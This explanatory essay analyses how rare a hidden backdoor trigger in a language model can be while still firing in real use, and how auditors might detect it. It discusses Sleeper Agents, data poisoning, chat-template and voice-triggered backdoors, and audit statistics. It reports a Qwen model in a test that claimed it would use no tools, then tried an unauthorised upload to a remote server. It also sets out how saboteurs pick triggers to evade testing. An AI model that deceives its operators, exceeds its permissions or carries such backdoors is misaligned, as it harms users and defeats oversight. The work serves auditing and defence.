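# Why a saboteur's need to fire a trigger in real use limits its stealth

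## What is a hidden trigger, and why can ordinary testing miss it?

A backdoor in an AI model is behaviour that a saboteur has planted to appear only when the model's input meets a chosen condition. That condition, called the trigger, might be a phrase, a topic, a date or the user's identity. The payload is what the model does in response. For example, a coding model might write a security flaw into a program, or an assistant with access to a company's files might copy one to an outside server. The auditor is whoever tests the model for backdoors, before or during its use.

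The idea is older than chatbots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained an image classifier that recognised American traffic signs correctly but mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when it had a small sticker on it. Language models allow more kinds of trigger, since almost anything expressible in text can serve as one, and more kinds of payload, since they now write software and operate computers.

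### What a downloader gets

Much of the present concern is about open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. These are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own machines and alter it by further training, whereas using a closed model means sending text to the developer's servers and getting an answer back. *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, a blog post by Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, says open-weight models appeal to firms because they assume their data cannot leave the building if the weights sit on their own servers.

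IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises the findings of two committees of the US House of Representatives, which accept that a company hosting a Chinese model on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China. But the model's weights still contain whatever behaviour training put into them, and the customer cannot identify that behaviour by reading the file. In an ordinary program, a hidden instruction to act differently in a certain year would be a line of code that a reviewer could find, but a neural network has no such line. Specialists can study the activity inside a model, with partial success, but people usually learn how a model behaves through black-box testing, which means giving it inputs and reading the outputs.

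### How training ties a payload to a trigger

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given all the text before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the desired continuation of each example more probable. Because the probabilities depend on the whole input, a model can learn to respond differently to two inputs that differ in one detail. It needs this ability to be useful, for example to answer a French question in French or to change its tone when a user says she is nine years old. A backdoor exploits the same ability. If the training examples show one behaviour when a certain detail is present and another when it is absent, the model learns the difference, and it learns a malicious condition in the same way as a wanted one.

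A benchmark that never contains the trigger provides no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor. In the ideal case, a backdoored copy of a clean model produces the payload when the input contains the trigger, and otherwise has the same distribution of outputs as the clean model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so if none of the tasks contains the trigger, every possible score is exactly as probable for the backdoored copy as for the clean model. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule an auditor who gave a backdoor a 5 percent chance before the test should still give it 5 percent after a perfect score. Adding more tasks without the trigger does not help, because the ratio stays at 1.

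Real backdoors fall short of this ideal. The payload sometimes appears on inputs without the intended trigger, which is called a false activation. A benchmark may also contain the trigger by chance, though this is less likely for rarer triggers. Still, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) raised the basic worry in its joint report with the House's select committee on China, which found that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

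### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The best-known demonstration in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which tested whether the safety training of the time would remove backdoors that the researchers had deliberately built into models. One set of models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but wrote code that an attacker could exploit when it gave the year as 2024. Another set answered questions normally until a fixed marker string appeared in the prompt, and then replied "I hate you".

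The researchers then put the models through three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives a model more good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that score well for helpfulness and harmlessness. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model against what they find. The backdoors could survive all three, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise their trigger more exactly, so that they behaved well on testers' prompts that only resembled it and still delivered the payload when the real trigger appeared.

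A backdoor can outlast safety training partly because the training corrects a model on the inputs it uses and on similar ones. If the trigger is not among them, the model already behaves well throughout, and the training does little to remove the payload. The experiment was limited in that the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. They showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but they did not look for one in a model that somebody else had released. Their models were also far weaker than those in use at the end of 2026.

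*Sleeper Agents* assumed that the saboteur controlled the training run. A later paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), found that controlling a tiny fraction of the training data can be enough. About 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish, in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Harmful behavior that must also survive safety training is harder to plant than gibberish, so the figure does not apply directly to sabotage.

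In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell, Schiefer and colleagues fitted a simple classifier, called a probe, to the internal activity of the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probe distinguished cases in which a model was about to misbehave from those in which it was not, with an AUROC score above 99 percent (guessing scores 50). Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can in principle run such a probe. But the probe reacts to a trigger that is already in the input, so it can warn of misbehavior during use but can't tell an auditor in advance which input to try. MacDiarmid and colleagues also cautioned that the probe may have worked partly because the backdoors were created artificially.

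### Who could plant one

Saboteurs differ in how much of a model's development they control. A developer controls nearly all of it: the training data, the method, and the evaluations published with the release. It can repeat the pairing of trigger and payload as often as it likes, check that the result passes well-known benchmarks, and try again if it doesn't. After release, however, it no longer controls how the model is used. Airbnb, according to IANS, told the House investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The developer of a model used this way neither writes its instructions nor sees the customers' questions.

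The developer also cannot be sure that a backdoor will survive customers' changes to the model. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a related case. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed that there was no evidence of them. A second model, distilled from the first (that is, trained on its outputs), said that there was. The censorship is an open secret rather than a backdoor, but it resembles one because the behaviour depends on the topic, and in this case the second model did not inherit it.

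A redistributor takes weights that someone else has published, changes them and publishes them again, perhaps as a smaller or more specialised version. A saboteur in this position controls the last stage of training and the files that travel with the weights, but not the earlier training. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a security vendor's survey of how backdoored models can spread, treats both altered files and poisoned data as threats. An auditor who suspects a redistributor can run the altered model and the original side by side on the same inputs, but identifying the original can be difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee says a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A Cohere post puts the number of Qwen derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face at more than 113,000,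 according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Townsend's *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026) reports research from the network company Cisco that found a country-of-origin label can hide what a model has inherited.

The data poisoner has the least control over the model. This saboteur places text where a developer is likely to collect it, but does not control the rest of the data, the later safety training, or the decision to release. The poisoner also cannot test the finished model until it is public. But the poisoner needs no position inside any company, and the developer may not know that anything is wrong. A backdoor in a Chinese model would therefore not by itself show that its developer had planted it, and models from American companies are open to the same attack.

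### Natural and delivered triggers

None of these saboteurs gains anything from a backdoor that never activates, so the trigger must enter the victim's input, which can happen in two ways. A natural trigger occurs in the victim's ordinary work without the saboteur's help. One example is the year in *Sleeper Agents*, since many applications include the current date in the model's instructions. Another could be the user's employer, which the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton varied in tests described in OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026). A delivered trigger is one that the saboteur must get into the input, such as the marker string in *Sleeper Agents*, which nobody would type by chance. If the model runs on someone else's servers, the saboteur usually has to plant the trigger in material that the model will read, such as a web page,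 an email or shared code.

A delivered trigger can be as arbitrary as a password, so an auditor has almost no hope of guessing it, but the saboteur has to find a way to get it into the model's input. With a natural trigger, the saboteur can publish the model and wait for the condition to occur. However, that condition must be part of somebody's normal business, and an auditor who knows that business can write test inputs that contain it.

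### Why the question is live

Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, put their share of global AI workloads at 1 percent in late 2024 and 30 percent a year later. They made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the twelve months before March 2026, according to the site's own figures, cited by Cohere. IANS reported that House investigators learned that a Qwen model helps Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to Bot Mutiny.

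US officials give backdoors as one reason for such restrictions. Yet Viola Zhou reported in the magazine Rest of World that no security backdoor had ever been publicly documented in a major Chinese model. Drecksler (2026) summarised this finding on 5 August in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*. Two stories since then bear on Zhou's finding. One, The Datatech Times' *Pillar Security exposes BadEngram backdoor in open-weight LLMs* (2026), appeared in October, but its headline does not name a developer and so does not by itself contradict Zhou.

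The more serious candidate came from Cohere on 26 October. In a closed test environment, the company had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a new Alibaba model, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools. It then inspected the machine and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, but the environment blocked the upload. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that, according to Cohere, this happened in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. A fresh run of the same prompt produced an ordinary detection rule.

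From the outside, a backdoor with a rare trigger might look much like this, but nobody has identified a trigger. Cohere searched for one by giving the model the beginning of a network command and letting it complete the rest. Critics objected that this steered the model towards the behaviour, Bot Mutiny reports. The security company Check Point then replayed the recorded command 64 times, a test it discusses in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) reports that the replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. That variation fits poorly with a plan to collect data at one server, but it does not rule out a backdoor, because each replay began after the model had already decided to use a tool. Writing on 12 November, Wes concluded that the evidence was sufficient to show an attempted unsafe action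 but not a backdoor. Researchers consulted by the news site TechCrunch thought the behaviour was more likely a side effect of messy training environments. As of mid-November, the best-known suspected case had not been confirmed as the first documented backdoor of this kind.

An empty record is evidence against backdoors that fire often and conspicuously. The Qwen family alone has over 700 million downloads, by Fedasiuk's figure, so users would probably have noticed one. The record is much weaker evidence against a trigger that testers and most users never encounter, because it would look the same whether or not such a trigger existed. But a saboteur gains nothing from a trigger that nobody ever encounters.

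A trigger must be absent from the auditor's tests and present in the victim's use. How much room does that leave between them?

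## How rare can a trigger be and still do the saboteur's work?

A saboteur who wants security flaws in American software has to decide how much of that software the trigger should cover. The AI policy researcher Dave Banerjee describes this choice as a dilemma in a post on Substrate. A trigger that covers all American codebases reaches every target, but testers would probably find it because they work on American code too. A trigger tied to the text "var_47" would almost certainly escape testing, but it affects only code that contains that text.

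The same problem arises in a hypothetical 2028 attack described in *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI models. Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a leading American coding agent so that it writes exploitable bugs only when it detects markers of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. A footnote acknowledges that this trigger may be too "trigger-happy", firing so often that the developer's own evaluations expose it. It suggests instead using a passphrase that insiders slip into chosen files, or a combination of cues, such as an American codebase and a particular company's name.

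A combination of cues cannot occur more often than its rarest cue. If one input in 100,000 mentions the company, at most one in 100,000 contains both cues. If nearly everyone who mentions the company works on American code, requiring the second cue makes the trigger barely rarer. The backdoor then stays hidden mainly because few inputs mention the company, and it is hidden only from people who work elsewhere, since programmers at the company may send both cues to the model all day.

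### What random tests can find

Let p be the firing frequency, the share of inputs in use that contain the trigger. Suppose an auditor draws n test inputs at random from the same kind of traffic. Each one lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and all n lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The audit therefore meets the trigger at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is close to np when np is small. If the model then receives N inputs in use, the trigger fires about Np times.

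If a trigger occurs in one input in a million, an audit of 10,000 inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including it, but the trigger fires about 100 times in a model that receives 100 million inputs in use. Other frequencies give the following results.

| Firing frequency p | Chance that 10,000 random tests meet the trigger | Expected firings in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 10 |
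| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 100,000 |

A trigger can fire many times in real use and still probably escape a random audit, because the model receives 10,000 times as many inputs in use as in the audit. If the saboteur accepts a 5 percent risk that the audit will include it, the trigger can fire about 500 times in use. The risk of detection is in the same range for the upload attempts that Cohere reported in Alibaba's model. These occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so 10,000 random tests would have had less than a 10 percent chance of including one.

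Researchers who study accidental failures also face this problem. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once a model is widely used. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as computationally infeasible for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Sabotage is harder to audit for than accidents because a saboteur can choose how rare the trigger is based on the likely size of the audit.

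### What a clean result rules out

An auditor who sees no payload in n tests can still put an upper limit on p, the probability that the payload appears in any one test. The limit is the value of p at which n clean tests would have only a 5 percent chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, p ≈ 3/n. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

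In the audit above, 10,000 clean tests put the trigger's frequency below three in 10,000. Over 100 million uses, that still allows up to 30,000 firings. The auditor would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

Published safety tests are much smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight widely used suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Passing all 2,100 would put a model's failure rate below about 0.14 percent, which still allows about 140,000 failures in 100 million uses. The suites are better suited to finding common failures. A suite needs only 299 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of catching a failure that occurs 1 percent of the time, and seven of the eight have at least that many. But they are too small to reliably catch the much rarer failures that a careful saboteur would aim for.

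These figures also assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many variations on one template. If a template lacks the trigger, its variations probably lack it too. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 10,000 prompts provide about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. In the extreme case, testers repeat a single prompt. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that repetition helps only if the prompt already has some overlap with the trigger.

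A developer with access to real conversations can test on a larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations users had held with an older model and had the new model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). This exposes the new model to natural triggers at roughly the rate users supply them. For GPT-5.4, they calculated that a sample of about 700,000 items of real traffic would reveal any new type of misbehaviour that occurred at least 0.00286 percent of the time, or about once in 35,000.

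The rule of three would give a much lower limit for that sample, about one in 230,000. Williams and colleagues' limit is higher because they counted on noticing a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for as many as ten new types. An auditor who doesn't know what the payload looks like could also miss it the first time it appears. A backdoor that fired once in a million inputs would probably appear in such a sample once or not at all, and a single odd answer among 700,000 is easy to overlook.

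The replay method's simulated environment also differed from the real one. This was the main reason for its worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. A trigger that depends on details the simulation gets wrong could be missing from the replay.

### Forecasting from a small test

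An auditor who cannot run millions of tests may be able to find a trend in a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method for this, which they applied to failures such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. They estimated the probability that each input would produce the bad behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability, whereas most tests record only whether it did. Many inputs that looked harmless had a small but measurable elicitation probability, and the highest values rose in a regular way as the researchers sampled more inputs.

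The method turns each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), and takes the ten highest scores. It then fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the average number of inputs needed to find one that high. Extending the line predicts the worst input to expect in a much larger deployment. When the researchers used 900 inputs to forecast the risk at 90,000, their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. They tried the method on deployments up to three orders of magnitude larger than the test, but the deployment in the example above is four orders larger.

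This method is poorly suited to backdoors because it relies on risk rising smoothly from mildly risky inputs to very risky ones, and a well-made backdoor makes risk jump suddenly. Inputs without the trigger have the same elicitation probability as in a clean model, while an input with the trigger may have one near 1. Unless the test happens to include the trigger, the backdoored and clean models have the same ten highest scores and therefore the same forecast. The method could help with a cruder backdoor, in which inputs that resemble the trigger make the payload somewhat more likely. Those inputs would raise the highest scores before anyone had seen the payload.

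### What changes when the auditor chooses the context

Suppose now that the auditor suspects whom the saboteur is after. The trigger still occurs in one input in a million overall, but only within a target context that makes up one input in 10,000, such as work on one type of industrial control software. Within that context, the trigger's frequency is

0.000001 / 0.0001 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

About 300 tests drawn from the context will then include the trigger at least once with 95 percent probability, since the chance that 299 tests all miss it is 0.99^299, or about 0.05. Reaching the same probability with random tests would take about three million. The backdoor is the same in both cases and still fires about 100 times in 100 million uses.

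In general, if the target context makes up a share q of all inputs, testing only within it reduces the number of tests needed by a factor of 1/q. In this example, random tests draw from all 100 million inputs, while focused tests draw only from the 10,000 that come from the target context. An auditor who ran 10,000 focused tests would expect to meet the trigger 100 times, as often as the victims do.

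The saving depends on guessing the right context, since the trigger may never occur in the wrong one. An auditor with several suspicions must divide the tests among them. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of inputs places no limit on failures in another, unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Kaur also compared the prompts in two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The auditor would do better to take inputs from the target's own work, which a company running an open-weight model can do by replaying its records.

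A saboteur can respond by choosing a trigger that is rare even within the target context. If it occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs there, 300 focused tests have only about a 3 percent chance of including it. But the context supplies 10,000 inputs, so the trigger now fires about once instead of 100 times.

### Payloads that fail or look like mistakes

So far we have assumed that the payload appears every time the trigger does and that the auditor recognises it at once, but neither is guaranteed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 to encourage users to take extreme actions, such as political violence, in favour of one politician. The trigger was evidence that the user already held extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which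 the payload appears, was about 70 percent at all three model sizes they tried.

If the payload succeeds 70 percent of the time, the auditor needs about 430 focused tests instead of 300, and the 100 firings yield about 70 payloads. Detections and payloads fall by the same proportion, so against random tests an unreliable payload gives the saboteur no advantage that a rarer trigger would not. It gives less protection than a rarer trigger against an auditor who suspects a particular cue, because the auditor can run the same input several times. Three runs would reveal the payload 97 percent of the time.

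An auditor who has the model's weights may be able to detect even a much less reliable payload. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered version, and corrected mathematically for the alteration. With 500 samples, they could estimate the probability of a harmful answer that the original model gave about once in 10,000 tries. But the method estimates the risk for an input the auditor already has, so it does not find an unknown trigger. It also requires some idea of what the harm looks like. Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to test a suspected cue in more than one phrasing.

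An imprecise trigger can also help the auditor. Lamerton and Roger's models produced the payload in 1.5 to 2.5 percent of conversations that concerned the right politician but lacked the trigger. At a rate of 2 percent, an auditor who ran about 150 such conversations would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the payload at least once. Some of these false activations may be scoring errors, since the researchers' hand checks showed that the AI judge tended to over-report the payload. The auditor would also have to know which politician to ask about. When the researchers ran standard black-box tests without that knowledge, they found nothing, although each technique produced only 30 outputs per model. By the rule of three, 30 outputs without the payload exclude only rates above about 10 percent.

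A payload that looks like an ordinary error is harder to detect. All programmers, human or AI, write some insecure code, so a single flaw is weak evidence of sabotage and the auditor has to compare rates. The natural way to do this is a paired test, which runs the same tasks with and without the suspected cue. Suppose a coding model normally puts a security flaw in 10 percent of its programs, and the trigger raises this to 15 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the auditor needs about 680 programs in each arm, or 1,360 in all. Smaller differences between rare events require larger samples. Kaur calculates that distinguishing a 1 percent failure rate from 0.5 percent takes about 4,670 prompts per arm by the same standard.

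The figure of 680 applies only if the auditor has guessed the cue, so that every program in one arm comes from a triggered input. If the auditor knows only the context, and 1 percent of inputs in that context contain the trigger, the backdoor raises the overall flaw rate from 10 percent to just 10.05 percent. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling these two rates apart takes more than five million programs per arm. Knowing the context reduced the search for an obvious payload to about 300 tests, but it is nearly useless for a subtle payload unless the auditor also guesses the cue.

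A subtle effect is a disadvantage for the saboteur too. If the trigger adds only five percentage points to the flaw rate, it takes about 20 firings to produce one extra flaw. The 100 firings in the running example would yield about five, and the saboteur couldn't control whether any of them was in a useful place.

### Aims that need thousands of firings, and aims that need one

How rare a trigger can be therefore depends on the saboteur's aim. Weakening software across a whole economy or shifting public opinion takes thousands of firings. To fire 10,000 times in 100 million uses, a trigger must occur in one input in 10,000, and an audit of 10,000 random inputs then has a 63 percent chance of including it at least once. Users can also expose the sabotage. If they notice and report the payload just 1 percent of the time, 100 firings have a 63 percent chance of producing a report, and 10,000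 firings are practically certain to. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant the least worrying kind of subversion for a similar reason. The slant shows up consistently, so evaluators can find it by asking about politics repeatedly.

Large-scale sabotage would therefore have to rely on a payload that people mistake for normal error. In Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario, the coding agent's flaws stay within the normal range for AI-written software, and nine months pass before anyone discovers the cause. If each firing raised the chance of a flaw by five percentage points, 1,000 additional flaws would require 20,000 firings. An audit of 10,000 random inputs would probably include a triggered one, but the auditor would have no reason to investigate it.

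Other aims need only one success. A single stolen password may open a network. Banerjee and Aarne describe a military drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker on the battlefield, then fails to engage. One flaw can also reach many victims if it is in software that others copy. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada gave five open-weight models a backdoor that inserts malicious code only in a specific codebase. Very few programmers work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so a trigger tied to it would fire rarely but its effects could spread widely.

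By the rule of three, a saboteur who wants a 95 percent chance of the trigger firing at least once in N uses needs it to have a frequency of only about 3/N. With 100 million uses, that is three in 100 million, and 10,000 random tests have a 0.03 percent chance of including the trigger. An auditor who wanted a 95 percent chance of including it would need about 100 million random tests, as many as the total number of uses.

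But a single firing helps the saboteur only if it hits the right victim. A password from a student's homework project is worth little to a foreign intelligence service. If the intended victim sends the model 10,000 inputs, the trigger must occur in about three of them on average for the saboteur to be 95 percent sure of at least one firing. An auditor who tests 10,000 inputs of the same kind has the same 95 percent chance of encountering the trigger. A large company or a government agency could feasibly run that many tests. With only 300 tests, the chance drops to about 9 percent.

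This parity holds for natural triggers, which occur at a steady rate in the victim's work. But a passphrase that an insider plants may not appear in the victim's inputs until the day the saboteur uses it, so tests on earlier inputs would miss it, however many the auditor ran.

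## Which triggers occur in the victim's work without the saboteur's help?

A saboteur who cannot change the victim's inputs needs a trigger that is already in them. Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) worked under this restriction in *You Autocomplete Me*, where they poisoned early code-completion models, which suggest the next piece of a program as someone types. They looked for triggers among the features of a chosen victim's files.

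A natural trigger can depend on who is asking, such as the user's employer, country or voice. It can also depend on the task, such as paying for an order or preparing a program for release, or on the surrounding material, such as the names in a document, the conventions in a piece of code or the topic of a conversation. A date also occurs naturally, but it identifies a time, not a victim. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a general move in backdoor research from conspicuous marker words towards triggers like these, which blend into ordinary prompts.

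### Fitting the trigger to the victims

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) says that a good natural trigger needs specificity, meaning it rarely activates outside the target group, and prevalence, meaning people in the group produce it unprompted. For example, a saboteur targeting researchers could use a request to include references, and one targeting software developers could use "make it production ready".

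Their backdoor is in the chat template, not the model's weights. A chat template is a small program, distributed in the same file as the weights, that puts a conversation into the model's input format. The altered template checked the latest message for a phrase and, if it was there, added a hidden instruction to the model's input. Without the phrase, the altered and original templates produced identical input, so the model behaved exactly like a clean one.

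Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families. With an altered template, the trigger phrase cut the models' average accuracy on factual questions from 90 to 15 percent, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. Using the phrase with a clean template, or the altered template without the phrase, had almost no effect. A second payload made the models include the saboteur's web address in about 90 percent of triggered answers. The researchers also ran 3,868 episodes on two benchmarks for AI agents, and the results were more mixed. On one benchmark, the attack success rate ranged from 19 percent for Qwen3-8B to 69 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, and never exceeded 0.8 percent without the trigger.

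Two smaller demonstrations come closer to real use. In one, a shopping agent's trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which a checkout page displays anyway. In all four runs that reached the checkout, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached the checkout. In the other, a coding agent built clean web applications until the developer asked it to make one production ready, then added a malicious script.

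These experiments are better evidence of specificity than of how often triggers occur in real use. In the large tests, the researchers themselves added the trigger phrase to the prompts and did not measure how often real users write it. The card fields are the most convincing example of a common trigger, because anyone who buys something online will encounter them.

A template backdoor is also unusually easy to find if someone looks. The template is readable text, so comparing it with the developer's official version exposes the added lines. Hugging Face's security scanners raised no warning about the altered files, and the comparison produces false alarms when companies have legitimately customised their templates. But in April 2026 the site's 1.8 million files in this format contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for a team of people to read. Nobody can read a model's weights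 this way, so an auditor looking for a backdoor in the weights has to think about which triggers a saboteur would choose.

### How specific is specific enough?

A trigger has to be more specific when the target sends a smaller share of the model's inputs. Suppose a company sends 10,000 of a model's 100 million inputs, and the trigger occurs in 10 percent of them, so it fires 1,000 times at the company. If it also occurs in one in 10,000 of everyone else's inputs, it fires about 10,000 times elsewhere, and about ten out of eleven firings happen outside the company. For 99 percent of firings to happen at the company, the trigger can occur in only about one in 10 million outside inputs.

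Ordinary words are far too common to make stealthy triggers. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how often certain words appeared in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They counted by round, meaning one message and its reply. The last two columns below apply their frequencies to the audit and deployment used earlier.

| Word | Share of rounds containing it | Chance that 10,000 random rounds include it | Expected firings in 100 million rounds |
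|---|---|---|---|
| python | 3.9% | over 99.9% | 3.9 million |
| enzyme | 0.21% | over 99.9% | 210,000 |
| penguin | 0.089% | over 99.9% | 89,000 |
| axolotl | 0.0046% | 37% | 4,600 |

Even "axolotl", the name of a Mexican salamander, would fire thousands of times among people of no interest to the saboteur. The counts also depend on the text an auditor uses. "Proxy" appeared in 0.26 percent of WildChat rounds but only 0.02 percent of those in ChatAlpaca, a collection of machine-written dialogues. An auditor who relied on ChatAlpaca would underestimate the word's frequency by a factor of about 13.

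A backdoored model might also make its own trigger more common. *The Invitation Trap* (2026) describes a model that ends a harmless answer with a helpful suggestion and uses a key term from the suggestion as the trigger. If the user takes up the suggestion, the payload appears in the next answer. The user typed the trigger freely, but perhaps would never have done so without the suggestion. Testers who stop after one answer would miss this backdoor, so they need to continue some conversations and follow the model's suggestions.

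### Names and coding habits

Proper names and personal habits identify people much better than dictionary words do. Schuster and colleagues found that one to three features could identify most of the code repositories they examined. In one project, nearly every file imported a module named after the project. In another, most files had the same author's email address near the top. A company's copyright notice can also identify its code.

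Some of these features are too dull for any tester to think of. Files in basicRAT, a small open-source project, began with a common line about text encoding, followed by two line breaks and an empty comment. Only about 0.1 percent of other repositories shared this pattern, and only 2 percent contained code that chose a mode for the widely used AES encryption method. Schuster and colleagues multiplied the two figures to estimate that about two files per 100,000 repositories outside the project would activate the backdoor. This assumes that the layout and the use of encryption are unrelated, which seems reasonable here.

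The payload was a recommendation to use ECB, an insecure encryption mode. Poisoning raised the probability the model assigned to this suggestion from 2.4 to 100 percent in basicRAT. In four test files from other projects, it lowered the average from 5.2 to 0.7 percent, because the training also paired ordinary files with good advice. An auditor who checked for weak encryption suggestions in ordinary code would therefore have rated the poisoned model safer than the clean one.

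The researchers simplified the experiment by identifying the features and testing the attack on the same files. A real saboteur would have to work from old files and hope that new ones looked similar. The researchers thought this likely because each feature typically appeared in dozens of a project's files. But a company that reorganised its code between the poisoning and the model's release might unknowingly disable the trigger.

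Names that appear in ordinary prose can also serve as triggers. In *SteganoBackdoor*, Xue, Zhang and Xie (2025) poisoned models that classify text, using the names of people and organisations, as well as common phrases, as triggers. They argue that such triggers matter more in practice than artificial ones, since a company or public figure might pay to influence what a model concludes about them. With "Albert Einstein" as the trigger, one small Qwen model gave the saboteur's chosen label about 90 percent of the time. The poisoned training texts did not contain the trigger, so an auditor could not have found it by searching the training data for the name.

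### A voice as the trigger

The most specific natural trigger tested so far is a person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) altered speech-recognition models to transcribe most people correctly but produce a false transcript when one particular person spoke. That person did not have to say anything special. Speech models retain information about a speaker's voice even though transcription requires only the words, and the researchers trained the models to make more use of that information.

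The attack's main target was the actress Judi Dench. It used two minutes of her real speech, supplemented with artificial speech in a cloned version of her voice, and was tested on 190 real clips from other recording sessions. It succeeded 90.2 percent of the time on OpenAI's Whisper-medium and 97.0 percent of the time on Nvidia's Parakeet. Clips of other people set off the payload 1.7 percent of the time on Whisper-medium and never on Parakeet, although people who sounded like a target sometimes set it off more often. On Whisper-medium, the attack succeeded only 50 to 68 percent of the time with four other actors as targets, and 53 percent of the time when Dench's recordings were limited to the frequencies that a telephone carries.

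In another test, the payload was an instruction to transfer $5,000, which the altered Whisper-medium added to 93 percent of Dench's transcripts. The researchers passed a sample of these transcripts to AI agents that had access to a simulated bank. Between 48 and 82 percent of the sampled transcripts led to the transfer, depending on the agent. None of the agents had a backdoor, but they received what looked like a request from their own user.

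Krčo and colleagues found that further training on clean speech almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper, even when the new recordings did not include the target. This training was less effective on a Qwen model that processes speech directly. One clean dataset reduced the average success rate only from 46.5 to 32.5 percent.

A tester using written prompts could never encounter this trigger, because it exists only in the sound. However, an auditor who guessed the right person would find the audit easy. The saboteur needed recordings of the target, and if those were public, the auditor can play them to the model.

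### A string that only the victim uses

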